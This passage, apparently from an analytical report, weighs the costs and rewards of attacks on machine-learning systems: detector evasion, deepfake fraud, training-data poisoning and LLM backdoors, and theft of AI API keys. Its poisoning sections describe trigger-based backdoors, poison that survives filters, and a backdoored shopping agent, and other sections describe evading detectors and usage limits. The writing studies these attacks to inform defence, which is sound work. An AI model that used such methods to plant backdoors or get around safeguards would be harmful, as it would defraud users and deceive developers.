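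The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Many of the tricks interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers have used such methods for decades. One page asked for a "Passwrd". Six pages had neither the company's name nor its logo, which must also have made them less convincing to victims.

The researchers admit that they cannot prove how phishers made these pages, since a blurred logo could in principle come from a gradient calculation. They infer that the phishers guessed, because guessing takes little effort and works.

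A more serious problem is that the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so the analysts would never have seen a page that it confidently labelled harmless. The researchers also picked out suspicious pages by eye, so they could have missed the best adversarial examples, whose changes are too small to see. The study therefore shows that simple tricks were common in July 2022 but can't rule out computed ones, although its economic argument makes it unlikely that there were many.

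Simple tricks can also beat defenders who are expecting an attack. In a 2020 contest described in the paper's appendix, some teams built malware detectors and others tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The best detector stopped 77% of submissions and had a layer designed to detect attackers who were probing it. The winning attackers got all their samples past every detector by embedding each malicious program inside another program.

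### Why human time changes the ranking

Researchers often measure the effort an evasion attack takes by the number of queries it sends to the target. Apruzzese and colleagues tested that measure on a contest that ran for 42 days in August and September 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the code so that each page still looked the same but scored below 0.1 on seven detectors. They could see the scores, which real phishers usually can't. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked those teams by how few queries they made.

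| Place | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Finished on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, finished by day 42 |

The third-placed contestant used almost twice as many queries as the winners, but spent only 12 person-days on the work, while the winners spent up to 84. If a query cost one cent and a day of skilled work cost $300, the winners would have saved $2.88 by using 288 fewer queries and spent up to $21,600 more on the extra 72 days. At the same prices, the fourth team's 9,982 queries would cost less than $100. If the automation really took little work, that team may have had the cheapest attack of all.

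These are calendar days, and nobody recorded the hours worked. The winners said they had waited to see how others did, so the 84 days probably overstate their effort. They also said they first planned to copy the detectors using many queries, but switched to careful manual changes because the leaderboard favored fewer queries. Criminals have no leaderboard, so they would have less reason to switch.

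Sending a detector many queries can still expose an attacker. Facebook's first layer of defenses, for example, would likely catch someone who sent nearly 10,000 automated requests. A criminal therefore has to choose between automation, which defenders can notice, and skilled work, which costs money. Blurring a logo takes little automation or skill, so it avoids most of that risk and expense.

### When the prize is someone's identity

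A spam post may earn a fraction of a cent, but passing an identity check can let a criminal open a bank account or sign documents as somebody else. When the reward is larger, the criminal can afford to spend more on each attempt.

The largest known case is from China, where a government tax office used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals obtained photographs of other people and used *deepfakes*, realistic AI-made images or video, to imitate the movements of a live person. They took $77 million, according to Raff and colleagues. They fooled the AI system with a convincing picture of the right person, which counts as evasion, but nothing in the account suggests that they calculated gradients.

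Recent cases in Europe look similar. Over several months, a man in the Netherlands used doctored photographs of real people to open 47 accounts at the bank ABN Amro, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). Criminals used the accounts for purposes including helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank. An Amsterdam court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, and he owes the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

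That is less than €300 per account, but it is only the amount he must repay the bank. The accounts may have been worth much more to the fraudsters. A shortage of money mules limited how much Herley's bank thieves could steal. A criminal who can open accounts in strangers' names needs fewer mules, so getting past a face check can make other thefts more profitable.

Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia in August 2026, according to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026). He allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which can be used for legally recognised electronic signatures in Spain. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he used face-changing software, altered photographs and forged documents, along with a custom lighting rig that imitated the documents'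 security features on camera. The software failed briefly during a video check and showed his real face. Investigators linked him to more than 320 phone lines across 24 devices, many of them registered under stolen identities.

This is far more preparation than a phisher puts into cropping a logo, as one would expect given the larger prize. He seems to have put the effort into props, phones and stolen identities, and little or none into studying a model. SC Media's account doesn't make clear whether software or a person was judging the video. That may have mattered little to him, since a good enough imitation fools both, while an adversarial example fools only the software, and often only one version of it.

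In June 2026 India's cybercrime centre responded to this kind of fraud by urging banks and financial technology firms to strengthen their checks on new customers immediately, according to The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026). But a warning doesn't measure losses, and the arrests mostly provide evidence about people who made mistakes. A criminal who beat one bank's face check without being detected would not appear in any of these reports.

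Criminals have also used deepfakes to take large sums without having to beat a detector. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a scheme that used fake voices and video of executives and lawyers. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram through AI impersonation. Both schemes took more than the Chinese tax fraud. A criminal with a good deepfake can aim it at a face check or at an employee who can move money, and the employee may well be the better target.

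### How much defence is worth buying

In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing to suggest a share anywhere near that. Raff and colleagues note that only six of 28 companies surveyed in 2020 were ready to assign staff to making their models harder to fool.

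Apruzzese and colleagues want defenders to start with the attacker's decision, which they set out as a grid:

| | Attack costs little | Attack costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit to attacker | Very likely | Likely |
| Low benefit to attacker | Likely | Unlikely |

The defender combines this likelihood with the damage a successful attack would do to estimate the risk, then compares the risk with the price of a countermeasure. A high risk with a cheap countermeasure calls for action, a low risk with an expensive one does not, and cases in between may or may not.

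The grid leaves out opportunity cost. It rates a high-cost, high-benefit attack as likely, and getting a phishing page past a good detector could be one. But if blurring the logo gets the same page through at no cost, the phisher gains nothing extra from the expensive attack. Defenders need to compare each attack with the cheapest one that would achieve the same result.

Raff and colleagues describe two drawbacks for defenders of making a model *robust*, meaning hard for attackers to fool. Training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the finished model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs because it has to ignore weak clues that are useful but easy to fake.

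Leave training costs aside and let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, q the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of being fooled divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as anything else. Setting the two models' expected losses equal shows how much accuracy, z, the company can afford to give up:

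z = kqA ÷ (1 − q + kq)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, then k = 1 and z = qA. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, so the company can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If only 0.1% of inputs are attacks, it can give up at most 0.095 points.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models, but this depends heavily on k, the cost of being fooled relative to that of an ordinary mistake. If being fooled costs ten times as much, the same formula lets accuracy drop to about 86.3% before the robust model is no longer worth using. They recognise this and make exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models go into other companies' software. A bank may get its money back from an ordinary borrower it approved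 by mistake, but is unlikely to recover it from a fraudster who has moved it to an uncooperative country. Their ratings of how likely each kind of attack is rest on their own judgement, so the formula is more useful than their general conclusion.

Another reason to hesitate over robust models is that the usual training prepares them for small changes within a fixed limit, and would probably do little against a missing logo or a deepfake of the right face. Cheaper measures may work better. Raff and colleagues suggest making people register before they can query a model, retraining it every few months so that old attacks stop working, and having experts check a random sample of its decisions. The checks would also let the company estimate q. For the Chinese tax office, they recommend registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

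Game theorists have studied when an attacker would choose to attack. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) gives each side a payoff equal to its total reward minus its initial and ongoing costs. For the attacker, this is the profit equation, with F as the initial cost and N × c as the ongoing cost. In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) set the values in a more general game using 300 measurements of different models' accuracy and robustness and the amount of computing each side used.

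They found that some cheap computed attacks are worthwhile, including ones that earlier researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice. One is a *universal perturbation*, a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to many inputs. It has a fixed cost and almost no cost per target, so it scales in Herley's sense. Another uses a substitute model and only a few rounds of calculation. These findings are the best evidence against the view that criminals will never compute their inputs. But their cost model includes only computing costs and leaves out the engineering, which Berlin considered the expensive part.

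### Planning for the worst attacker

Many security researchers reject this way of choosing defences. They hold that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows everything about it except the secret key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Secrets leak, and a defence that relies on attackers' ignorance can fail for every user on the same day. A more capable attacker may also appear next year. And only one person has to develop a difficult attack if that person then sells it to others, as happens in the market for exploit kits.

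An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues raised a careful version of this objection. The reviewer wrote that it is reasonable to design for attackers who can only send queries, but not to rely on a defence that works only because attackers don't know what it is. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted the distinction and agreed that it would be better for every proposed defence to withstand an attacker with perfect knowledge. But they thought it unfair to reject research on weaker attackers, who are the ones companies are likely to meet. Companies have limited budgets, and money they spend on defending against a hypothetical expert can't be spent on stopping the blurred logos that already get through.

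Raff and colleagues add, much as Schneier did, that an attacker with perfect knowledge has usually broken in already and can do something simpler. For example, an intruder who could secretly alter a medical scan so that a model misses a cancer could more easily change the patient's record.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that a defender may want as many correct answers as possible, while the attacker profits only from particular errors. A phisher, for example, gains nothing when a detector mistakes one harmless shop for another. So it is a mistake to treat every loss to the defender as an equal gain to the attacker, as worst-case analysis often does.

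Merkle and colleagues agree with the economists about secrecy. In their game, a rational defender hides as much of the system as possible. Hiding a model raises the attacker's costs and is often cheap, so it makes sense as one of several defenses, provided the others still work after a leak.

Little of the research on attacking and defending machine learning fits what criminals need. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 63% used images as test material, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% included experiments on a real deployed system. The research could still help criminals, because 51% of the papers came with public code.

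The case for worst-case planning gets stronger as attacking a model becomes easier relative to other attacks. Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves its ordinary security and its models' performance but not their robustness, attacking a model will eventually become the easiest way in. In the 2021 contest, skilled people needed days or weeks to rewrite a phishing page to beat seven detectors. An AI system that could do the rewriting would save much of that time.

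It is already realistic to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge of some products. Anyone can buy antivirus software and study it at home, where no automated system counts their queries. Researchers did this with a product from Cylance, whose detector had a list of features that marked a file as safe. They worked out what was on the list and added strings from it to malicious files, which the detector then passed as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider this one of the few cases where a more robust model was among the only workable remedies. Finding the strings took expert work, but anyone who had them could reuse them on other malicious files with almost no effort.

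## Why do criminals rarely poison training data?

Researchers have shown that planting poisoned training data can cost as little as $60, but criminals seem to almost never do it, probably because much more has to go right afterwards and they have little influence over most of it. The attacker acts before the model exists, then has to wait for strangers to train on the planted material, release the model and put it to work somewhere useful to the attacker. A phisher who blurs a logo, by contrast, soon finds out whether the trick worked.

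### How rare is it?

Crime statistics don't help here, so the best evidence comes from researchers who have looked for cases. Raff and colleagues started from *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. They dropped cases that had no detailed account or in which people did everything by hand, and added well-known papers that claimed to be realistic. None of the final eight cases involved poisoning by an attacker with only partial or minimal knowledge of the model. A 2022 survey of poisoning research, which they cite, gave no real-life examples.

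Leaving out attacks done by hand excludes the most famous case, Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, Twitter users taught it to write racist posts. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of MITRE's early list, has 11 cases, two of which involve poisoning. They are Tay and a 2020 episode involving VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. According to PromptRiskDB, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many of the samples had come through a virus-sharing platform. The Twitter users earned nothing from Tay, and the motive in the VirusTotal case is unclear.

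In the July 2026 edition of ATLAS, MITRE grades each technique by how far anyone has taken it. Training-data poisoning has the top grade, "Realized", which means the attack has happened outside laboratories. The grade does not depend on whether the attacker sought or made money.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that someone had bought web domains listed in two image datasets and replaced the pictures. In the smaller dataset, one domain fitted the pattern, but its buyer was a speculator whose server answered every picture request with an advertisement. In the larger one, LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

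The speculator owned the lapsed domains a poisoner would need and used them to show advertisements. Carlini and colleagues note that criminals also buy lapsed domains to spread malware, steal data from visitors or take over email addresses that depend on the domain. A poisoner would have to give up these uses, all of which pay sooner than poisoning would.

Some poisoning would escape every one of these searches. A well-made backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and a company whose model misbehaved once would probably blame an ordinary error. Outsiders cannot inspect the private data that companies train on. The search of the two image datasets could have missed swapped pictures that closely resembled the originals. But a thief's victims eventually lose money, and repeated losses through the same model would give investigators something to trace. So the lack of known cases is fairly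 good evidence that nobody has made large, repeated profits from poisoning, but much weaker evidence that training sets are clean.

### How cheaply can someone plant the data?

Most early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. Carlini and colleagues asked how an outsider could gain that ability. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some owners let their domains lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

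The team bought six domains from each of ten datasets, returned an error message instead of pictures, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also found a way to poison datasets built from Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a predictable schedule, and a bad edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently, even though editors usually undo vandalism on the site within minutes.

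The researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. Altering 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, they made an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. The researchers assumed that the attacker had $1,000 to spend on domains with suitable captions, so the often-quoted $60 would not have bought the attack they tested. The tests also produced only wrong labels. To make money from those, an attacker would have to find a buyer, perhaps a shop that wants a rival's product photos blocked.

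The team warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten datasets now use digital fingerprints that reveal a swapped picture. Three newer datasets still came without these fingerprints.

Researchers had usually assumed that poisoning a language model required controlling a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean writing an impractical amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share hardly matters. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

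Attacks with 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. In a smaller experiment, the team gave an existing model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

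Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and the gibberish it produces is worth little to a thief. Anthropic's account of the study says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce flawed code or bypass safety rules. Anthropic also doubts that the number of documents was ever the attacker's main problem. The hard part is getting a page into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee that for one poisoned page could simply make the page longer.

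The cheapest results come from *fine-tuning*, in which a company trains an existing model further on a small set of examples for a particular job. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) used the same model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples each time, and changed only which examples they poisoned. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. To find the strong combinations, they fine-tuned and tested a model hundreds of times or more, then used the results to predict which untested combinations would work. One small benchmark took about 76 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI models. The paper estimates that this much cloud computing would cost roughly $75 to $150.

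In the main tests, the trigger made a model refuse harmless requests, answer with a command that deletes files, or agree to harmful requests. In another test, which came closer to theft, two poisoned examples made a shopping agent in a simulated store buy one particular expensive item in 91% of trials in which the user asked for sneakers. The method also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, which refused harmless requests 72% of the time when the trigger was present.

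These trials show how much an attacker gains from practice, but an attacker can't practise on a real victim. They would have to rehearse on a stand-in and hope that it resembled the victim's model, data and training method. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the amount of clean data and kept the same poison, success fell to zero under one training method but reached 71% in some runs under another. When they tried combinations chosen for one model on nine others, those combinations beat random ones on six of the nine models for two of the behaviours and on four for the third. They did not test poisoning of a model's initial training, defences designed to detect poison, or whether a person reading the data would notice anything.

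### What has to happen before the attacker gets paid?

A gang that wants to steal from companies through their AI bookkeeping assistants might try to plant a backdoor that changes the bank details on an invoice whenever a certain supplier's name appears.

The gang must first get its material into the right dataset, but it does not know which company will build the assistant that bookkeepers end up using, which model that company will choose, or what data went into the model. Many of the 800 downloads that Carlini and colleagues counted may have led only to a research paper or to nothing.

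The poisoned data must then get past the filtering that developers do before training, and the backdoor must survive the further training they give a raw model before selling it. In the language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The earlier studies they review do not settle whether backdoors survive the training that makes a model helpful and safe.

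Filtering may not be much of an obstacle to poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poisoning attack on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's writing even though the writing never mentions it. Their poison survived 11 defences that clean or alter the data, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. They report that a defender could not filter it out even when told exactly how they had placed it. They also used the method to plant behaviour triggered by a password, and they recommend examining the trained model as well as the data. A skilled gang might therefore get past the filters, but a developer would still have to choose to train on the gang's data.

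The gang must then wait, perhaps for many months, until the model is public. It can then try its trigger, but if nothing happens, it cannot tell whether the developer never collected the poisoned data, filtered it out or removed the backdoor with further training. In one of the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, 82% of randomly chosen sets of poisoned examples never produced the desired behaviour. The researchers could discard a failure within minutes and try another set, but the gang gets one attempt per release. Anthropic points out that defenders have an advantage because they can study the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a particular poison.

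If the backdoor works, someone still has to trigger it where money changes hands. A gang that types the trigger itself affects only its own conversation with the model. It could put the trigger in an invoice that the assistant will read, but then it could try writing plain instructions there instead and skip the poisoning. A trigger that customers supply unprompted, such as a request for sneakers, avoids this problem, but the developer's testers may well ask for sneakers too and discover the backdoor.

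Finally, the gang has to collect the money and keep it. Like Herley's bank thieves, it would need money mules. Once victims complain, the developer can return to data from before the attack, as Raff and colleagues recommend. That would cut off the income from every customer at once. A state that wanted to sabotage the companies' accounts could skip this step, and so could a vandal who only wanted the model to produce gibberish.

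### The sums

Suppose the gang's campaign costs $20,000, mostly for people's time, accounts and help moving the money. The chances in this table are invented, and probably generous.

| What has to happen | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A developer of a suitable model trains on the planted data | 50% | 50% |
| The backdoor survives filtering and later training | 40% | 20% |
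| The model goes to work where the trigger appears and money moves | 50% | 10% |
| The gang collects the money and keeps it | 50% | 5% |

No single step looks hopeless, but the campaign succeeds only 1 time in 20. To break even on average, the gang needs a successful campaign to pay $20,000 ÷ 0.05 = $400,000. If the gang knows another attack that would turn the same $20,000 into $60,000, a successful poisoning would have to pay $60,000 ÷ 0.05 = $1.2 million to match it.

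Cheaper planting therefore changes little. If planting the data accounts for $1,000 of the $20,000 cost and becomes free, the break-even payout falls only from $400,000 to $380,000. If instead the backdoor's chance of surviving doubles to 80%, the payout falls to $200,000. The studies with the most strikingly low prices reduce the cost of planting, which was already a small part of the total.

A patient gang could do better by delaying most of its spending. Suppose it spends $5,000 at the start and the other $15,000 only if the trigger works in the released model, which happens 20% of the time. Its average outlay is then $8,000, and it breaks even if a successful attack brings in $160,000. A gang might take that gamble alongside its other crimes. But to match an attack that returns three dollars for every dollar spent, a successful poisoning would still have to bring in $480,000, and none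 of these figures account for the wait.

The great attraction of poisoning is that a single poisoned model can reach all its users at almost no extra cost. That makes it a scalable attack in Herley's sense, and small thefts could add up. If the shopping agent's backdoor earned the gang $50 per sale, the gang would need 8,000 sales to collect $400,000 and 24,000 to collect $1.2 million. But each buyer would receive an overpriced item they had not chosen, and many would ask for a refund. The payments would also all lead to the same seller.

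A gang can instead buy access to a company's network, often through a stolen password. At the average price of $439 that Chainalysis reported for early 2026, $20,000 buys access to about 45 networks. Much of this cheap access is hard to use, but the buyer can quickly find out which purchases are any good. If only one of the 45 leads to a ransom of about $60,000, the median that Chainalysis traced for 2025, the gang receives three times what it spent on access. It would also have to pay for other things, such as ransomware and negotiators, but it could still recover its $20,000 without waiting for anyone to train a model.

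### Why spam filters were different

If this explanation is right, we would expect criminals to poison data where the reward is quick and direct, as it is with spam filters. Nisos, a security company, lists attacks on Gmail's spam filter among its real-world examples of data poisoning.

Email services let users mark messages as spam or legitimate, and their filters can learn from those marks. A spammer who controls many accounts can send spam to them and mark it as legitimate. If a filter learns from enough of these false labels, it starts letting similar messages into other people's inboxes.

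A spammer who poisons a spam filter's training data avoids almost every obstacle in the bookkeeping example. The spammer knows who will use the data, because the company that collects the labels also runs the filter. The filter has to learn often to keep up with new spam, so the result comes quickly, and the spammer can check it by sending a message to their own account. The spam needs no special trigger. The spammer also doesn't need a new way to make money, since more delivered messages mean more income for a business that is already running.

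The calculation is much easier for a spammer, as these invented figures show. A spammer spends $500 on accounts and false labels, then sends 10 million messages. The share that reaches inboxes rises from 1% to 3%, so another 200,000 people receive the spam. At half a cent each, they bring in an extra $1,000. The spammer breaks even if the trick works half the time and lasts a single day. If it fails, the spammer loses $500 and can try something else the next morning.

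The email service can counter mislabelling by giving less weight to labels from new or suspicious accounts, and honest recipients also counteract it when they report the same messages. The case supports the explanation and shows that criminals are willing to attack the way a model learns, but it is unclear how much spammers have earned from mislabelling.

Developers can also train chatbots on the ratings that users give to answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested whether someone could use this feedback to teach a model false information that it would repeat to everyone. One group of tests used false headlines, including one about a 9% fall in the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. About 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect in these tests, although the small model agreed with false claims 34% of the time before any poisoning.

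Adding to the training data is as easy here as with a spam filter, because any user can rate an answer. But the attack lacks the other advantages of poisoning a spam filter. A fraudster would have to wait for the developer's next update, and by then the headline might be useless. The fraudster would also need a way to profit from a false belief about a number that people can check in seconds.

### Fine-tuning data and shared models

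Poisoning fine-tuning data avoids some of the uncertainty, because the attacker can choose a particular company and the datasets are small. The attack can also work on larger datasets. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and they needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

It is harder to say how an attacker would get the examples into the training data. Developers often collect fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an attacker might join or bribe, but the paper notes that researchers know less about whether this would work in practice. Raff and colleagues suggest having several people label each item, so that one dishonest worker has less influence. They also suggest cryptographically signing each example together with its label, so that any later change can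 be detected.

A narrower target also means fewer victims. A criminal who puts a backdoor in one company's assistant can steal only from that company and its customers, so each success has to be worth more. And someone with enough inside access to alter the training data may have simpler options, such as selling a working login.

An attacker can avoid datasets by training a model with a backdoor and sharing the finished file. They then don't have to get past a data filter or wait for a developer to train on poisoned data, and they can test the trigger as often as they like before release. But they still have to persuade somebody to build the model into a product that handles money, and hope that nobody removes the backdoor with further training.

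Hiding malware in a shared model file, as with the malicious models on Hugging Face, is also quicker than poisoning the model. MITRE grades malware in model files as "Realized" but poisoned models only as "Demonstrated", one level lower. The grades do not count attacks, but they are consistent with the incentives. Malware can give an attacker access to a computer within seconds of the download, while a backdoor earns nothing until someone uses the model. The backdoor's main advantage is that a scanner for malicious code will not find it, because the harmful behaviour is in the weights.

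Criminals have plenty of places to try either method. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which store ready-to-run software packages online. About 70% let outsiders write to them, and the company counted 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited. These figures count systems that were open to attack, not systems that anyone poisoned. The company also submitted a case to ATLAS that it describes as a real-world data poisoning attack on a model stored in this way. An intruder who can replace the model in one of these packages can probably also replace the program beside it with one that steals passwords and access keys and can start earning money the same day.

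## What do criminals already earn from stolen AI access and compromised AI software?

Access keys are the part of an AI system that criminals have most clearly turned into money. They steal the keys that companies use to pay for AI models and resell the access. Other criminals hide password stealers in software disguised as useful AI tools. Neither crime involves fooling a model or changing what it has learned. One victim's bill reached nearly $1 million, but the thieves probably kept far less.

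### How thieves find the keys

*LLMjacking* is the theft of paid access to AI models. Providers charge for each *token*, a small piece of text, that the model reads or writes. Many set no limit on usage and send the bill later, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, so a thief can run up a large charge before the account's owner sees the bill.

Some developers leave API keys in published code. Others lose their logins to infostealers or phishing, and a developer's login may let the thief create new keys, remove spending limits and switch off the alerts that would reveal the theft. Access brokers sell these logins, just as they sell logins for use in ransomware attacks. Antipov (2026) reports in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* that attackers have also exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI providers, to give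 themselves administrator powers.

A stolen key to an ordinary cloud account can be as useful to criminals as an AI key, because they can activate the account's AI services themselves. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes intruders doing this to several victims who had never activated any AI services. Criminals can therefore use old leaks of cloud keys to get AI access. The security company Truffle Security found more than 9,300 leaked keys to Amazon's cloud that were still active, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*. Constantin (2026), in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, reports that the 768 keys still gave full control of an account and that 88% of the leaked credentials researchers tested still worked.

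Searching for keys takes almost no human effort. A researcher who blogs as hrbrmstr put fake Amazon credentials on decoy servers (*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, 2026). Over six days, one operator took 53 sets of credentials and tried each on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator disguised the script as the web crawlers of well-known AI companies. When c, the cost per target, is this low, a thief can afford to check every server on the internet, even if hardly any of them hold a key.

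### From theft to bulk use

Antipov describes thieves testing stolen keys with requests that limit the model's answer to a single token, which cost almost nothing and cause no suspicious jump in usage. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines criminals' tools for sorting stolen Amazon credentials. Two of them checked whose account a credential belonged to, listed the available AI models and then tried several of Anthropic's. Another displayed AI access separately from the rest of the haul, with its own copy button. McCloskey could study only the visible part of that tool's code, but the design suggests that its makers expected people to want AI access for its own sake.

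In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz traced one key from theft to bulk use. The key came from a break-in at a company that supplies services to AI developers.

| When | What the thieves did |
|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | Sent one test request. It asked for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, failed, and then worked with Opus 5.5 |
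| The next four days | Sent 14 to 120 requests a day, probably to check that the key still worked |
| Day four | Tried one request on each of many companies' models, then checked the account's usage limits |
| The next 30 hours | Sent about 800,000 requests, of which about 90% succeeded, until defenders dealt with the key |

Three quarters of the successful requests went to Opus models. The thieves spread the requests across Amazon's data centres worldwide, so the usage limits blocked only about 6% of them.

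The four-day wait is odd, because the owner could have cancelled the key at any moment. The thieves may have been looking for a buyer, or keeping the key in reserve until other keys stopped working. Within half an hour of stealing it, they had confirmed that it worked, while the poisoner in the bookkeeping example might wait months to find out whether the attack had succeeded.

### Pooling and resale

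Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, its incident-response business, investigated during the year. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that attackers ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day at some of these companies, and that the total at some reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

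Google found that one group of criminals often breaks in and another sells the access, much as brokers supply access to ransomware gangs. Google calls the sellers' services "LLM Mixers". Unit 42 describes similar services, known as *transfer stations*, which advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. One advertisement offered access to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan, or about $5.

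The operator of a transfer station loads many keys into one server, and customers send their requests there instead of to the AI provider. The server picks a working key, forwards the request, returns the answer and records each customer's usage. If a key's owner cancels it, the server switches to another. Much of this software is free, and many stations run on the same few open-source programs, so the fixed cost, F, is low. In some cases Unit 42 handled, criminals had an exposed key working in a transfer station within minutes.

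One such service, Jet Night, sold "unlimited" access to leading models for about $60 a month. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Sugue reports that Jet Night shifted nearly $1 million of model costs onto one victim, and Antipov links it to an incident in which an attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Each request would have cost almost $2 if those requests made up the whole bill, but the press accounts do not establish that they did, so the costs may have built up over a longer period.

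Other thieves do more of the work themselves. A group that Google labels UNC6993 used stolen access to create more keys and switch on more services, and it "quickly" ran up over $100,000 in charges. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes this as six digits in six minutes, which goes well beyond the words it quotes from Google. Another attacker got around usage limits by constantly creating and deleting temporary accounts, and watched the victim's billing page to track the charges. A third set up a public service on the victim's systems and offered several companies' models under its own brand name.

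In 2024 the security company Sysdig estimated that a thief using the best models of the time could cost a victim over $100,000 a day, and Google has since seen bills of that size. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026, and links the campaign to a commercial marketplace. That total overstates the campaign's size, because by the end of January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate attacker with different aims, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

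### Who buys stolen access?

According to Unit 42, many customers for stolen AI access are ordinary developers who want cheap AI, and some live where the providers restrict access. They may not know that the keys are stolen. The operator of the service can read everything they send and secretly give them a worse model than the one they paid for.

Other customers are criminals, who would rather not pay for AI or use an account in their own name. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool for sale on a restricted forum. The buyer enters stolen keys, a budget and a list of targets, and the owners of the keys pay for the attack. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but the security company Bitsight could not verify this.

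CJ Moses of Amazon reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, the company's decoy servers received requests from criminals' AI agents built on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing security. The requests contained the agents' memory of the campaigns they were running. An agent normally sends this memory to the AI model it runs on, so the criminals had probably mistaken the decoys for AI services they could use for free.

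Some demand for stolen access may also come from companies that want to copy a model by distillation. OpenCode and CommandCode disclosed break-ins in October 2026 and blamed them on attempts at distillation.

### How much of the bill does the thief keep?

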